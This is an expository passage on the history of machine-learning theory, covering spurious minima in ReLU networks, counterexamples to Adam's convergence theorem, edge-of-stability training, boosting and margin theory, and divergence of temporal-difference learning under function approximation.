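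Without the extra width, a network's loss can have bad local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of k *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Another network of the same size generated the correct answers, so a perfect solution always existed. They nevertheless proved, with the help of a computer, that the loss can have local minima that are not global for k from 6 to 20. In experiments, gradient descent often ended up in one, and did so more often as k grew. Most of these failures disappeared when the trained network had slightly more units than the one that generated the data, much as the *Nature* article had suggested in 1986.

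The broad forecast that poor minima would defeat backpropagation was therefore wrong, although neural networks can have bad minima. According to its title, *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that Adam and stochastic gradient descent fail to reach global minima when training deep ReLU networks. But missing the global minimum doesn't necessarily make the result poor, because the loss can still be very low.

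### Adam and the slope it discounts

Developers rarely calculate the slope over all their data at every step. *Stochastic gradient descent* uses a small random batch instead. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced a refinement in 2014, Adam, which became the standard method for training large networks. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter x, one of its slope g and one of the slope squared:

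new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new x = old x − α × (new m)/√(new v)

The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly older values lose weight in the averages. Dividing by √v increases the step size for parameters with small slopes.

Kingma and Ba included a convergence theorem. In its setting, the algorithm picks a value of x at each step and then receives a loss function. The *regret* is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single value of x over the same steps. Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret per step shrinks to zero whenever the loss functions are convex (bowl-shaped or straight) and their slopes are bounded.

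Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, refuted this with a one-parameter problem. The parameter x lies between −1 and 1, and the loss functions repeat in a cycle of three: Cx, −x, −x, with C greater than 2. The losses in each cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best value is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), ends up at x = +1, the worst value.

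With C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and we can follow the cycle by hand. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives formulas for the pattern v settles into, which we use to calculate the values of v below. We ignore the gradual reduction of α and the boundaries at −1 and 1.

| Step in the cycle | Slope | v | Move by gradient descent | Move by Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 8.21 | −3α | −1.05α |
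| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | +α | +0.76α |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | +α | +0.97α |
| Whole cycle | +1 | | −α | +0.68α |

The one large slope pushes x left, the correct direction, but it also increases v at the same step, so Adam divides it by almost 3. By the time the small slopes arrive, the large slope's effect on v has mostly faded, so they count nearly in full. Adam therefore drifts right while gradient descent goes left.

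The error in the original proof was to assume that √v/α never decreases, which means that the effective step size never grows. This is true of AdaGrad, an older method that averages all past squared slopes equally, but in the example √v falls by almost two thirds within each cycle. A careful reader could have doubted this assumption, because researchers had introduced running averages to stop step sizes from shrinking as persistently as AdaGrad's.

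Reddi and colleagues also showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, which includes the usual 0.9 and 0.999, Adam fails on some convex problem. In their simulation with settings of 0.9 and 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. Their remedy, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far. In the three-step example, all the moves then have the same divisor, so they again add up to a move left.

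Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that the proof for AMSGrad, the repair to Adam, was also flawed. It treated settings that change over time as if they were equal, as the original proof for Adam had. They gave a counterexample to the faulty step and a new proof.

### Choosing the settings after the problem

Almost everybody continued to use Adam. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explained why this was more reasonable than it seemed. Reddi and colleagues had fixed Adam's settings first and then looked for a problem on which it would fail to converge, whereas developers choose settings for a problem they already have. Even if every setting fails on some problem, each problem may still have a setting that works.

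If we keep C = 3 in the three-step example and raise β₂ from 0.1 to 0.99, v stays close to 3.7 throughout the cycle, and Adam's total move is −0.51α, in the right direction.

Zhang and colleagues proved a general version for data divided into n batches. If β₁ is less than √β₂, and β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem, Adam approaches points where the slope is zero, or at least their neighbourhood if the batches disagree about where those points are. In the journal version, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues show that the sufficient value of β₂ approaches 1 as n grows, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/n⁵, though they do not claim that this power is the best possible. They also found problems on which Adam diverges to infinity when β₂ is too small. They tested 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two standard image datasets,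 and the training loss was about 1.4 times as high when both were small.

The theory also implies that smaller batches, and hence more of them, need a larger β₂. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. These results support the theory, although the theorem concerns whether training converges at all and the experiments measured which β₂ gave the best model.

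Heilman and Mohanty closed a remaining gap in the negative result by proving that for every fixed β₁ and β₂, including those with β₁ above √β₂, Adam fails on some cycle with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, if δ is a small enough positive number. Earlier counterexamples had needed very large slopes when the settings were close to 1. For β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.99, slopes of 2.005, −1 and −1 are enough, though the average regret is only 2δ/3, or about 0.003 per step. Heilman and Mohanty also found flaws in Zhang and colleagues' proof of divergence, which does not seem to cover all the settings it should, and suggested a modified example that should restore the result.

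Kingma and Ba's theorem about Adam was false, and no choice of fixed settings makes it true. Practitioners still believe that Adam trains neural networks well, a belief they never based mainly on the theorem.

### A speed limit for quadratic bowls

A developer also has to choose the step size α, and for a long time there was a clear rule for how large it could be. On a bowl with curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining distance x to the bottom by 1 − αλ. The steps converge if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be below 2/α.

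*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. With a step size α of 0.09, gradient descent is stable up to a curvature of 22.2, and each step multiplies x by −0.8. Starting from 1, x goes to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and settles at zero. If α is 0.11, the limit drops to 18.2 and each step multiplies x by −1.2. Now x goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and after fifty steps it is above 9,000.

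The loss surface of a neural network is irregular, but a bowl approximates it near any point. The *sharpness* is the largest curvature in any direction at the current parameters. Textbook analyses assumed that the sharpness stays below 2/α, where α is the step size, which guarantees that every step lowers the loss. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and others advised that the step size should never exceed 2 divided by the sharpness and should ideally be half that. Several modern convergence proofs for neural networks also concluded that the loss would fall at every step.

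Cohen and colleagues tested this by training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at each step and so removes the randomness of batches. One network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 small images. The sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/α, a tendency they named *progressive sharpening*. With α = 0.01, it eventually reached this limit, which is 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as they would on a bowl, and about 215 steps later the loss shot up.

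On a bowl, the swings would have kept growing. In the network, the loss came down again and kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the *edge of stability*. When they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new limit of 300. With a common form of momentum, in which each step also carries over a fraction β of the previous one, the limit on a bowl is (2 + 2β)/α, and the sharpness rose to that value instead.

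Training can obey the old rule by taking tiny steps, but it then needs many more of them. In a standard image network, the sharpness would have climbed from about 6 to 2,228 along the path that tiny steps follow. Staying below the limit throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in many architectures, including a small language model. The calculation for the bowl remains correct, but the forecast that a network could not be trained beyond that limit was wrong. The experiments also limit how much one can conclude from the proofs for very wide networks. Progressive sharpening weakens as width increases, and in the infinite-width limit of those proofs the curvature hardly changes. Ordinary networks sharpen dramatically, so they must reach a low loss in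 some other way.

The evidence had been in print for three years, in a table in a 2018 paper by Lei Wu and others. The table showed that sharpness at the end of training was approximately equal to 2/α, although stability requires only that it be below that value. In 2020, Stanisław Jastrzębski and others came close to conjecturing the whole phenomenon, but they concentrated on stochastic gradient descent, where the pattern is much harder to see.

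### How oscillation reduces the sharpness

The explanation depends on something a bowl lacks, which is curvature that changes from place to place. A loss with two parameters is enough to show the mechanism:

L = ½yx² − cy,

where c is a small positive number. The curvature in the x direction is y. One step of gradient descent gives

new x = (1 − αy)x

new y = y + α(c − ½x²).

While x is close to zero, y rises by αc at each step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 2/α, x swings from side to side, farther each time. When x² exceeds 2c, the second equation makes y fall. When y drops back below 2/α, the swings shrink, and the cycle can start over. If y returns to its old value, the average of x² over the cycle must equal 2c.

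Alex Damian and others showed in 2023 that the same thing happens on a general loss surface. A swing of size x along the sharpest direction adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss, so each step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. This term comes from the third-order part of the loss, which standard analyses leave out because they stop at the second order. Those analyses therefore missed that training itself was keeping the sharpness low, and treated low sharpness as a precondition for training.

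Following the individual swings is difficult, because several directions can oscillate at once and influence each other. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged them out. They modelled the smoothed path of the parameters w as

dw/dt = −α[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/α, so the equation has nothing left to fit. For the toy loss above, that value is 2c. The resulting path, the *central flow*, stayed close to the real one in experiments with practical networks, whereas the path of infinitely small steps drifted away. The flow also predicted how large the swings would be. Along it the loss falls steadily, so the rises and falls of the measured loss are the contribution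 of the oscillation.

The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the evidence for it is the accuracy of its numerical predictions. The first rigorous results covered simplified cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just under 2/α. In *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Gan (2026) studied networks with more parameters than they need, whose minima form a continuous surface. At the threshold, the parameters stop approaching this surface steadily and settle into a stable oscillation across it, while drifting along it to flatter regions. Gan proved that training then converges, under assumptions about the shape of the loss near the minima.

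Other training methods need a different measure of curvature. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that various optimisers settle at systematically different distances from the usual threshold. Most of the discrepancy disappears when the measure accounts for the curvature along the direction the optimiser moves and how closely that direction matches the gradient. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at any value one can calculate from the step size alone, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. Central flows assume progressive sharpening, whose cause Cohen, Damian and colleagues list as unexplained.

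## 1988 to 2010: Boosting weak learners, and why the result did not overfit

In the late 1980s, a few theorists asked whether many poor predictors could be combined into a good one. Their answer led to *boosting*.

### Slightly better than guessing

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that no efficient program can learn certain classes of rules unless it can also break well-known codes. They also distinguished two kinds of learner for yes-or-no problems. A *strong learner* reaches any accuracy short of 100 per cent that the user asks for. A *weak learner* only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, such as getting 51 per cent right. Both must run in a reasonable time, succeed with high probability and work on every distribution of examples, however common or rare each example is. Kearns and Valiant asked whether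 every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one.

Researchers had no settled opinion about the answer. In his class project *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) wrote that a positive answer "does not seem implausible". In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) recalled that a negative answer "did not seem implausible". The solution therefore surprised people but did not refute a firm prediction.

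There were good reasons to doubt that weak and strong learning are equivalent. Kearns described a problem in which 1 per cent of the examples are trivial and the rest are as hard as breaking a code. A program that answers the trivial ones and guesses the others is right 50.5 per cent of the time, and no program can do noticeably better. A weak learner must beat guessing on every distribution of examples, including those without the trivial ones, so this problem is not a counterexample. But it shows that any proof of equivalence must use that requirement.

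Kearns also ruled out the obvious method of running the weak learner many times on the same source of examples and taking a majority vote. In his example, each input is a setting of five switches, and it is positive whenever switch 1 is on. The learner starts with the rule "all five must be on", drops a switch when it sees a positive example with that switch off, and stops once it gets just over half of the positive examples right. Only 1 per cent of positive examples have switch 5 off, so at least 99 per cent of runs stop without dropping it. The vote then gets the positive examples with switch 5 off wrong however many runs take part, because nearly all the runs make the same mistake.

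### Schapire's proof

Schapire's method makes the weak learner look at different examples each time. It produces three rules and lets them vote:

- h₁ comes from the original source of examples.
- h₂ comes from a filtered source in which h₁ is wrong exactly half the time. Copying h₁ is useless there, so the learner has to find something new.
- h₃ comes only from examples on which h₁ and h₂ disagree.

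Suppose each rule has error a on its own source. Let p be the error of h₂ on the examples that h₁ gets wrong, and q its error on those that h₁ gets right. The filtered source contains both kinds equally often, so p + q = 2a. The vote fails if h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, which has probability ap, or if they disagree and h₃ is wrong. The error of the vote is therefore

ap + a[a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q] = a² + a(1 − a)(p + q) = 3a² − 2a³.

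The filtering does as well as three rules with independent errors would, without assuming independence. It reduces an error of 40 per cent to 35.2 per cent. The whole procedure can then serve as the learner in a larger copy of itself, and repeating this lowers the error to 28.4 per cent, then 19.7, 10.1, 2.8 and 0.2. Reaching 0.2 per cent takes six levels and up to 729 weak rules.

Weak and strong learning are therefore equivalent. If no efficient program can reach 99.9 per cent accuracy on some class of problems, then for at least some distributions none can reliably beat guessing either. Kearns had come close to this result in 1988, when he ended his project by listing three untested algorithms that trained each new rule on the failures of earlier ones and then combined the rules by vote.

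### AdaBoost

Schapire's construction was mainly a tool for proofs. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, presented a more practical algorithm, AdaBoost, which works on a fixed set of N training examples:

1. Give every example a weight of 1/N.
2. Ask the weak learner for a rule. Its weighted error ε is the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
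3. Multiply the weight of every example the rule gets right by β = ε/(1 − ε), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. Classify by a vote in which each rule has strength ln(1/β).

If ε is 0.4, then β is 2/3, and the total weight of the correctly classified examples falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which equals the weight of the misclassified ones. After rescaling, the latest rule is right exactly half the time, just as h₁ is in Schapire's filtered source. Its vote gets a weight of 0.41, whereas the vote of a rule with an error of 0.1 would get 2.20.

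The training error has a simple bound. Without the rescaling, each round multiplies the total weight by ε + (1 − ε)β, which equals 2ε. If the final vote gets an example wrong, the rules that were right about it hold at most half of the voting strength, so its weight is still at least 1/N times the product of all the √β. The combined weight of such examples cannot exceed the total, and therefore

training error ≤ product over all rounds of 2√(ε(1 − ε)).

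Let γ be the *edge*, the amount by which each rule beats chance, so that ε = ½ − γ. The bound is then at most e^(−2γ²T). With an edge of 0.1 and 1,000 examples, e^(−0.02T) drops below 1/1,000 at round 346. A single mistake would be an error of 1/1,000, so no mistakes can remain by then.

### The forecast from counting complexity

Low training error was not the final goal, and Freund and Schapire also bounded the error on new examples. If the weak rules come from a class with VC dimension d, a vote of T rules has a VC dimension of at most

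2(d + 1)(T + 1) log₂(e(T + 1)).

For d = 2, this bound is about 145 after five rounds and 68,500 after a thousand. A larger VC dimension allows a larger gap between training and test error. Once the training error is zero, further rounds cannot improve it, so by this reasoning they can only raise the test error.

Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Boosting the Margin* that the theorem predicts test error should eventually rise as more classifiers join the vote, a prediction they called "clearly incorrect". The theorem is true, but it gives only an upper bound, and the actual error need not rise with it. Freund and Schapire had already warned that the bound might be too high and might lead users to stop boosting too early. They had also noticed that on many problems test error kept falling, or at least did not rise, after hundreds of rounds.

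The best-known example comes from a dataset of printed letters, which Schapire and colleagues classified with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. One tree had a test error of 13.8 per cent. A vote of five boosted trees already made no mistakes on the training examples, and its test error was 8.4 per cent. The test error fell to 3.3 per cent after 100 trees and 3.1 per cent after 1,000, although the 1,000 trees together had more than two million nodes. For comparison, they tried *bagging*, in which each tree trains on a random resample of the data and all trees have equal votes. A thousand bagged trees had a test error of 6.6 per cent.

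Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes first observed the effect, and Ross Quinlan and Leo Breiman confirmed it. By 1998, results from boosting, a widely used method, had contradicted the rule that a classifier should stop growing once it fits its training data. This was almost twenty years before researchers across the whole field faced the same question about large neural networks.

### Margins

Schapire and colleagues explained the result by looking at the *margin* of each training example as well as the number of training mistakes. The margin is the share of the voting strength that supports the correct label, minus the largest share that supports any single wrong label. If the letter is an A, and 70 per cent of the strength supports "A", 20 per cent "H" and 10 per cent "R", the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means the example is classified correctly, and a margin of 1 means all the voting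 strength supports the correct label.

After five trees, all the training letters had positive margins, but 7.7 per cent had margins below 0.5, a share that fell to zero after 100 trees. AdaBoost continued to raise the weight of the examples with the narrowest majorities, so the vote kept changing while the training error stayed at zero.

For two labels, Schapire and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every weighted vote satisfies, for every θ above zero,

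test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + roughly √(d/(mθ²)),

where d is the VC dimension of the weak rules and m the number of training examples. The second term leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of rounds does not appear.

The proof works like an opinion poll. It replaces the full vote with a random sample of the rules, drawing each rule with probability proportional to its weight in the vote. If an example has a margin of 0.5, there is a less than 1 per cent chance that the average vote of 150 sampled rules falls more than 0.25 below the full result. This is true whether the full vote has a thousand rules or a million. A huge vote with large margins therefore behaves almost like a small one, and there are few enough small votes for the usual complexity argument to work. When the margins are thin, a small sample often gives a different result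 from the full vote, so the argument fails.

They also proved that AdaBoost increases margins. In the example with an edge of 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, their formula guarantees that every margin exceeds 0.05 after 673 rounds. The last 327 of those rounds, which come after the training error has reached zero, are therefore still useful.

The theory also identifies cases where boosting should fail. Suppose each weak rule either gives one point a label and all other points the opposite label, or gives every point the same label. This set of rules is very simple, with a VC dimension of 2, but a vote of at most 2m of them can fit any labelling of m examples. AdaBoost would slowly find such a vote, and it would predict new examples poorly. Its margins would be only about 1/m, so the margin bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

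Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who invented bagging, argued instead that boosting mainly reduces variance, the part of the error caused by chance differences between training sets. Lower variance cannot fully explain boosting's success. On one artificial dataset, boosting trees with a single split cut the error from 40.6 to 12.2 per cent while the variance, by Breiman's own definition, rose from 6.7 to 8.0.

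The margin theory's error bounds were far too pessimistic. They are informative only with tens of thousands of training examples, and AdaBoost did much better than they guaranteed. They could explain the shape of the test error curve on the letter dataset, but not why the error was as low as 3.1 per cent.

### Breiman's better margins and worse predictions

If large margins cause low test error, an algorithm that produces larger margins should predict better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this with a variant of AdaBoost called arc-gv. It changes only the voting strength, to

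ln((1 − ε)/ε) − ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the smallest margin of any training example so far. With ε = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, the strength drops from 0.41 to 0.20. Provided that the weak rules are good enough, the smallest margin approaches the largest value that any vote could achieve.

Breiman compared AdaBoost and arc-gv using decision trees with a fixed number of leaves, so that neither algorithm could benefit from larger trees. Arc-gv produced higher margins but had higher test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation "is not complete".

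Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 500 rounds, 16-leaf trees and ten random splits of each dataset. They confirmed Breiman's result but noticed that the trees had different shapes. In the table, depth is the length of the longest chain of questions in a tree, averaged over all the trees.

| Dataset | Test error (%), AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv |
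|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

A deep tree can isolate a few examples with a long chain of questions, and allowing greater depth increases the number of possible trees with 16 leaves. Reyzin and Schapire argued that arc-gv had achieved its larger margins by using more complex rules. The margin bound depends on the complexity d as well as the margin θ, so it does not favour arc-gv if both increase. As further evidence, they found that the gap between training and test error for individual trees was larger with arc-gv than with AdaBoost on all five datasets. On the breast cancer data, for example, it was 4.1 percentage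 points with arc-gv and 3.5 with AdaBoost.

This is a reasonable defence, but they found it after the fact, and it fits some results better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv's error was almost twice AdaBoost's, but the depths differed by less than 1 per cent and the gaps for individual trees differed by only 0.1 points.

For a cleaner test, Reyzin and Schapire held complexity fixed by switching to *decision stumps*, trees with a single split. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five datasets, but arc-gv no longer had better margins overall. On the breast cancer data, arc-gv's smallest margin was slightly higher, at −0.01 against −0.06, but its average margin was 0.07 against AdaBoost's 0.27. The 1998 bound depends on the whole distribution of margins, so it did not favour arc-gv here. Reyzin and Schapire found no weak rules of constant complexity that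 gave arc-gv the higher margins overall, so they could not run the decisive experiment.

Breiman had also proved a bound that was based only on the smallest margin and was sharper than the 1998 bound, which suggested that the smallest margin was what mattered. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) responded with a new bound that uses the whole distribution of margins and depends on exactly the same quantities as the 1998 bound. Its other results involve the average margin and how much the margins vary.

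Researchers have since used margins to design algorithms. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) uses votes with large margins to build a learner that needs as few examples as possible, up to a constant factor. Work on the bounds continues in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) and *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025). These theorems establish that large margins with simple rules are sufficient for low test error, but not that margins explain AdaBoost's success on a particular dataset. Schapire and colleagues doubted that any general theory could predict actual error rates accurately, because real data have structure that general assumptions leave out.

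### When some of the labels are wrong

Boosting can still overfit. In a few experiments test error rose slowly after an extremely large number of rounds, but wrong labels in the training data are a much more serious problem. In 2000, Thomas Dietterich compared boosted and bagged decision trees and found that boosting was more accurate when the labels were clean, but bagging did much better when a substantial share of them were wrong. AdaBoost raises the weight of examples that the current vote gets wrong, so the mislabelled ones gain more and more influence over training.

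Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2008 that random label errors can make AdaBoost and a large family of related methods no better than random guessing. For each method and any error rate above zero, they constructed a problem that the method solves with clean labels but fails in this way with noisy ones.

Four equally common examples are enough to see how this happens. The correct answer is yes for all of them, and two weak rules can vote with varying confidence:

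| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rule B | 0 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Rule A alone gets everything right. AdaBoost in effect minimises the average of e^(−v), where v is the total vote for the label given in the training data. If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, example 1 appears with both labels. A confident vote on it makes e^(−v) very large wherever the label is wrong, which holds the strength of rule A at about 1.1. Rule B helps on example 2 more than it hurts on examples 3 and 4, so its strength rises to about 10.4. The total for examples 3 and 4 is then 0.01 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 10.4, or about −0.09, so the vote gets both wrong.

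More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes that exactly 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. The loss that AdaBoost minimises is lowest at a bad classifier, even though a perfect one is available, so this failure is not overfitting in the strict sense.

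## 1995 to 2026: When reinforcement learning with approximation diverges

While boosting did better than its theory suggested, reinforcement learning researchers of the same period expected too much of a method that had worked in one celebrated program. The method failed on problems small enough to solve by hand.

### Correcting one estimate with another

In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes actions, receives rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. The *value* of a state, such as a position in a game, is the total reward the program can expect from there on, with each step of delay reducing a reward by a factor γ, the discount. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, estimates these values while the program runs. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it changes the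 estimate V(s) by

α × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

where α is the step size. The target r + γV(s′) contains another estimate, so the program learns without waiting for the final outcome. This is called *bootstrapping*.

Several researchers proved that if a program stores a separate value for every state in a table and keeps visiting every state, its estimates converge to the correct values. Backgammon has far too many positions for a table. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network that was given only the rules and played against itself. It became clearly better than conventional commercial programs, and better than similar networks trained on a large collection of expert moves. The program became famous as TD-Gammon.

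Tesauro warned that the convergence proofs covered only linear networks with linearly independent inputs, which need at least one parameter per state, and that in general the method might not converge. Others were more impressed by the result than by the warning. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, wrote that such successes inspired "great expectations". People showed their belief that an approximator could safely replace the table more in what they built than in published forecasts, so this reversal is milder than the refutation of Adam's convergence theorem.

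### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also gave a two-state example of failure. State A always leads to state B, and B leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The approximator has a single weight w and estimates the value of A as w and of B as 2w. It can represent the correct values exactly, with w = 0.

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, discuss what happens if the program updates only A. Suppose w starts at 1, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w moves a tenth of the way there, to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for B to 2.16 and the next target to 1.944. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 0.864. In general,

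new w = w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w,

so w grows by 8 per cent per update and about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. A step size of 0.01 only postpones this, to about update 966. The weight diverges for any discount above ½.

Gradient descent on a fixed bowl-shaped loss converges if the step is small enough. The temporal-difference update resembles gradient descent on the squared gap between estimate and target, but it treats the target as fixed, even though the target also depends on w. Gradient descent that includes this dependence minimises the loss ½(2γw − w)² = 0.32w², and each step shrinks w by 6.4 per cent.

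Each update of B reduces w by 4 per cent, because B's target of 1.8w is below its estimate of 2w. With one update of B for each update of A, w still grows by 3.7 per cent per round, but with two it shrinks. A program that followed the process from A would spend nearly all its time in B, so w would go to zero.

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's original version, there is no step size to blame. Each round refits both states at once by choosing the w that minimises

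(w − 2γ × old w)² + (2w − 2γ × old w)².

The solution multiplies w by 6γ/5 each round, so w diverges if γ exceeds 5/6. With a discount γ of 0.9, w again grows by 8 per cent per round. Anyone could have done this calculation by hand as soon as the method was published.

### Failures on easy control problems

Boyan and Moore had found the same instability in simulations, which they reported in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their problems, a program moves around a square in short steps until it reaches the goal in one corner, and each step adds a penalty. The lowest total penalty from any point (x, y) is exactly 20 − 10x − 10y. For each of 256 sample points, they calculated the penalty for the best step plus the estimated total penalty from where it led. They then refitted the approximator to the results and repeated the process.

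A linear formula took more than 500 rounds to reach the right answer, and Boyan and Moore classed this success as luck. A quadratic formula can also represent the answer exactly, and it fitted the intermediate results better, but it diverged. It underestimated the cost of reaching the goal from the opposite corner. The next round used that estimate, which made moving toward the corner look better than it was. The underestimate grew, and the final policy led away from the goal.

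More flexible approximators also failed. When Boyan and Moore added two costly puddles to the square, a method that fits small regions separately diverged, although it could fit the correct costs almost perfectly. A neural network with 80 hidden units diverged on the problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill. Boyan and Moore then removed bootstrapping by simulating whole paths to the goal and using the actual costs. This method found near-optimal policies on all of these problems.

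Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has six states and a linear approximator. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the policy under evaluation leads from five outer states to a single inner one, but the program samples all six equally often. The weights then grow without bound. A common version has seven states and eight weights, so the failure doesn't come from having too few parameters. Baird proposed following the true gradient of the squared gap, as in the calculation above, which guarantees convergence but in general to a different answer.

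Sutton (1995) replied to Boyan and Moore in a paper with the same main title, *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It presented successful examples that used sparse coarse coding, in which each weight affects only a limited region of states. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* proved convergence for a class of approximators that includes nearest-neighbour methods. These approximators predict an average of stored values, so they can't extrapolate like the one in the two-state example, where raising A's estimate by 1 raises B's by 2.

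### Sampling states as the policy visits them

Sutton also suggested that the failures all happened because the programs did not sample states as they occurred. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy formalized this in a theorem in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997). If the policy is fixed, the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the program updates each state as it visits it, then the weights converge with probability 1, given suitably shrinking step sizes and mild technical conditions.

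The reason is easiest to see when all rewards are zero. We can measure the size of the estimates by their average square, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Following the policy for one step leaves these frequencies unchanged, so the estimates for the next states are no larger on average than those for the current ones. The discount then makes the targets smaller. Fitting the approximator to the targets cannot make the new estimates larger than the targets, as long as the fit uses the same weights. Every round therefore shrinks the estimates towards zero. This argument fails if the program samples only A, because the next state is then always B, whose estimate is twice as large, and a discount of 0.9 is too weak to offset the doubling.

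Convergence does not guarantee accuracy. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* bounds the final error of the basic temporal-difference method at 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the approximator could achieve, where γ is the discount factor. The multiplier is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

They also proved a converse. However one fixes the sampling frequencies in advance, there is some process and some linear approximator for which the method diverges. The combination of three ingredients is therefore unsafe:

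- function approximation, which lets an update of one state change the estimates for others
- bootstrapping, which uses those estimates as targets
- *off-policy* learning, in which the training data do not come from the policy under evaluation

Sutton and Andrew Barto later named this combination the *deadly triad*. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, any two of the ingredients are safe together, and TD-Gammon succeeded because it learned from its own play. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks or a policy that changes during training, and TD-Gammon had both. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges on-policy. They called it somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with neural networks.

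### Deep Q-networks break the rule and usually work

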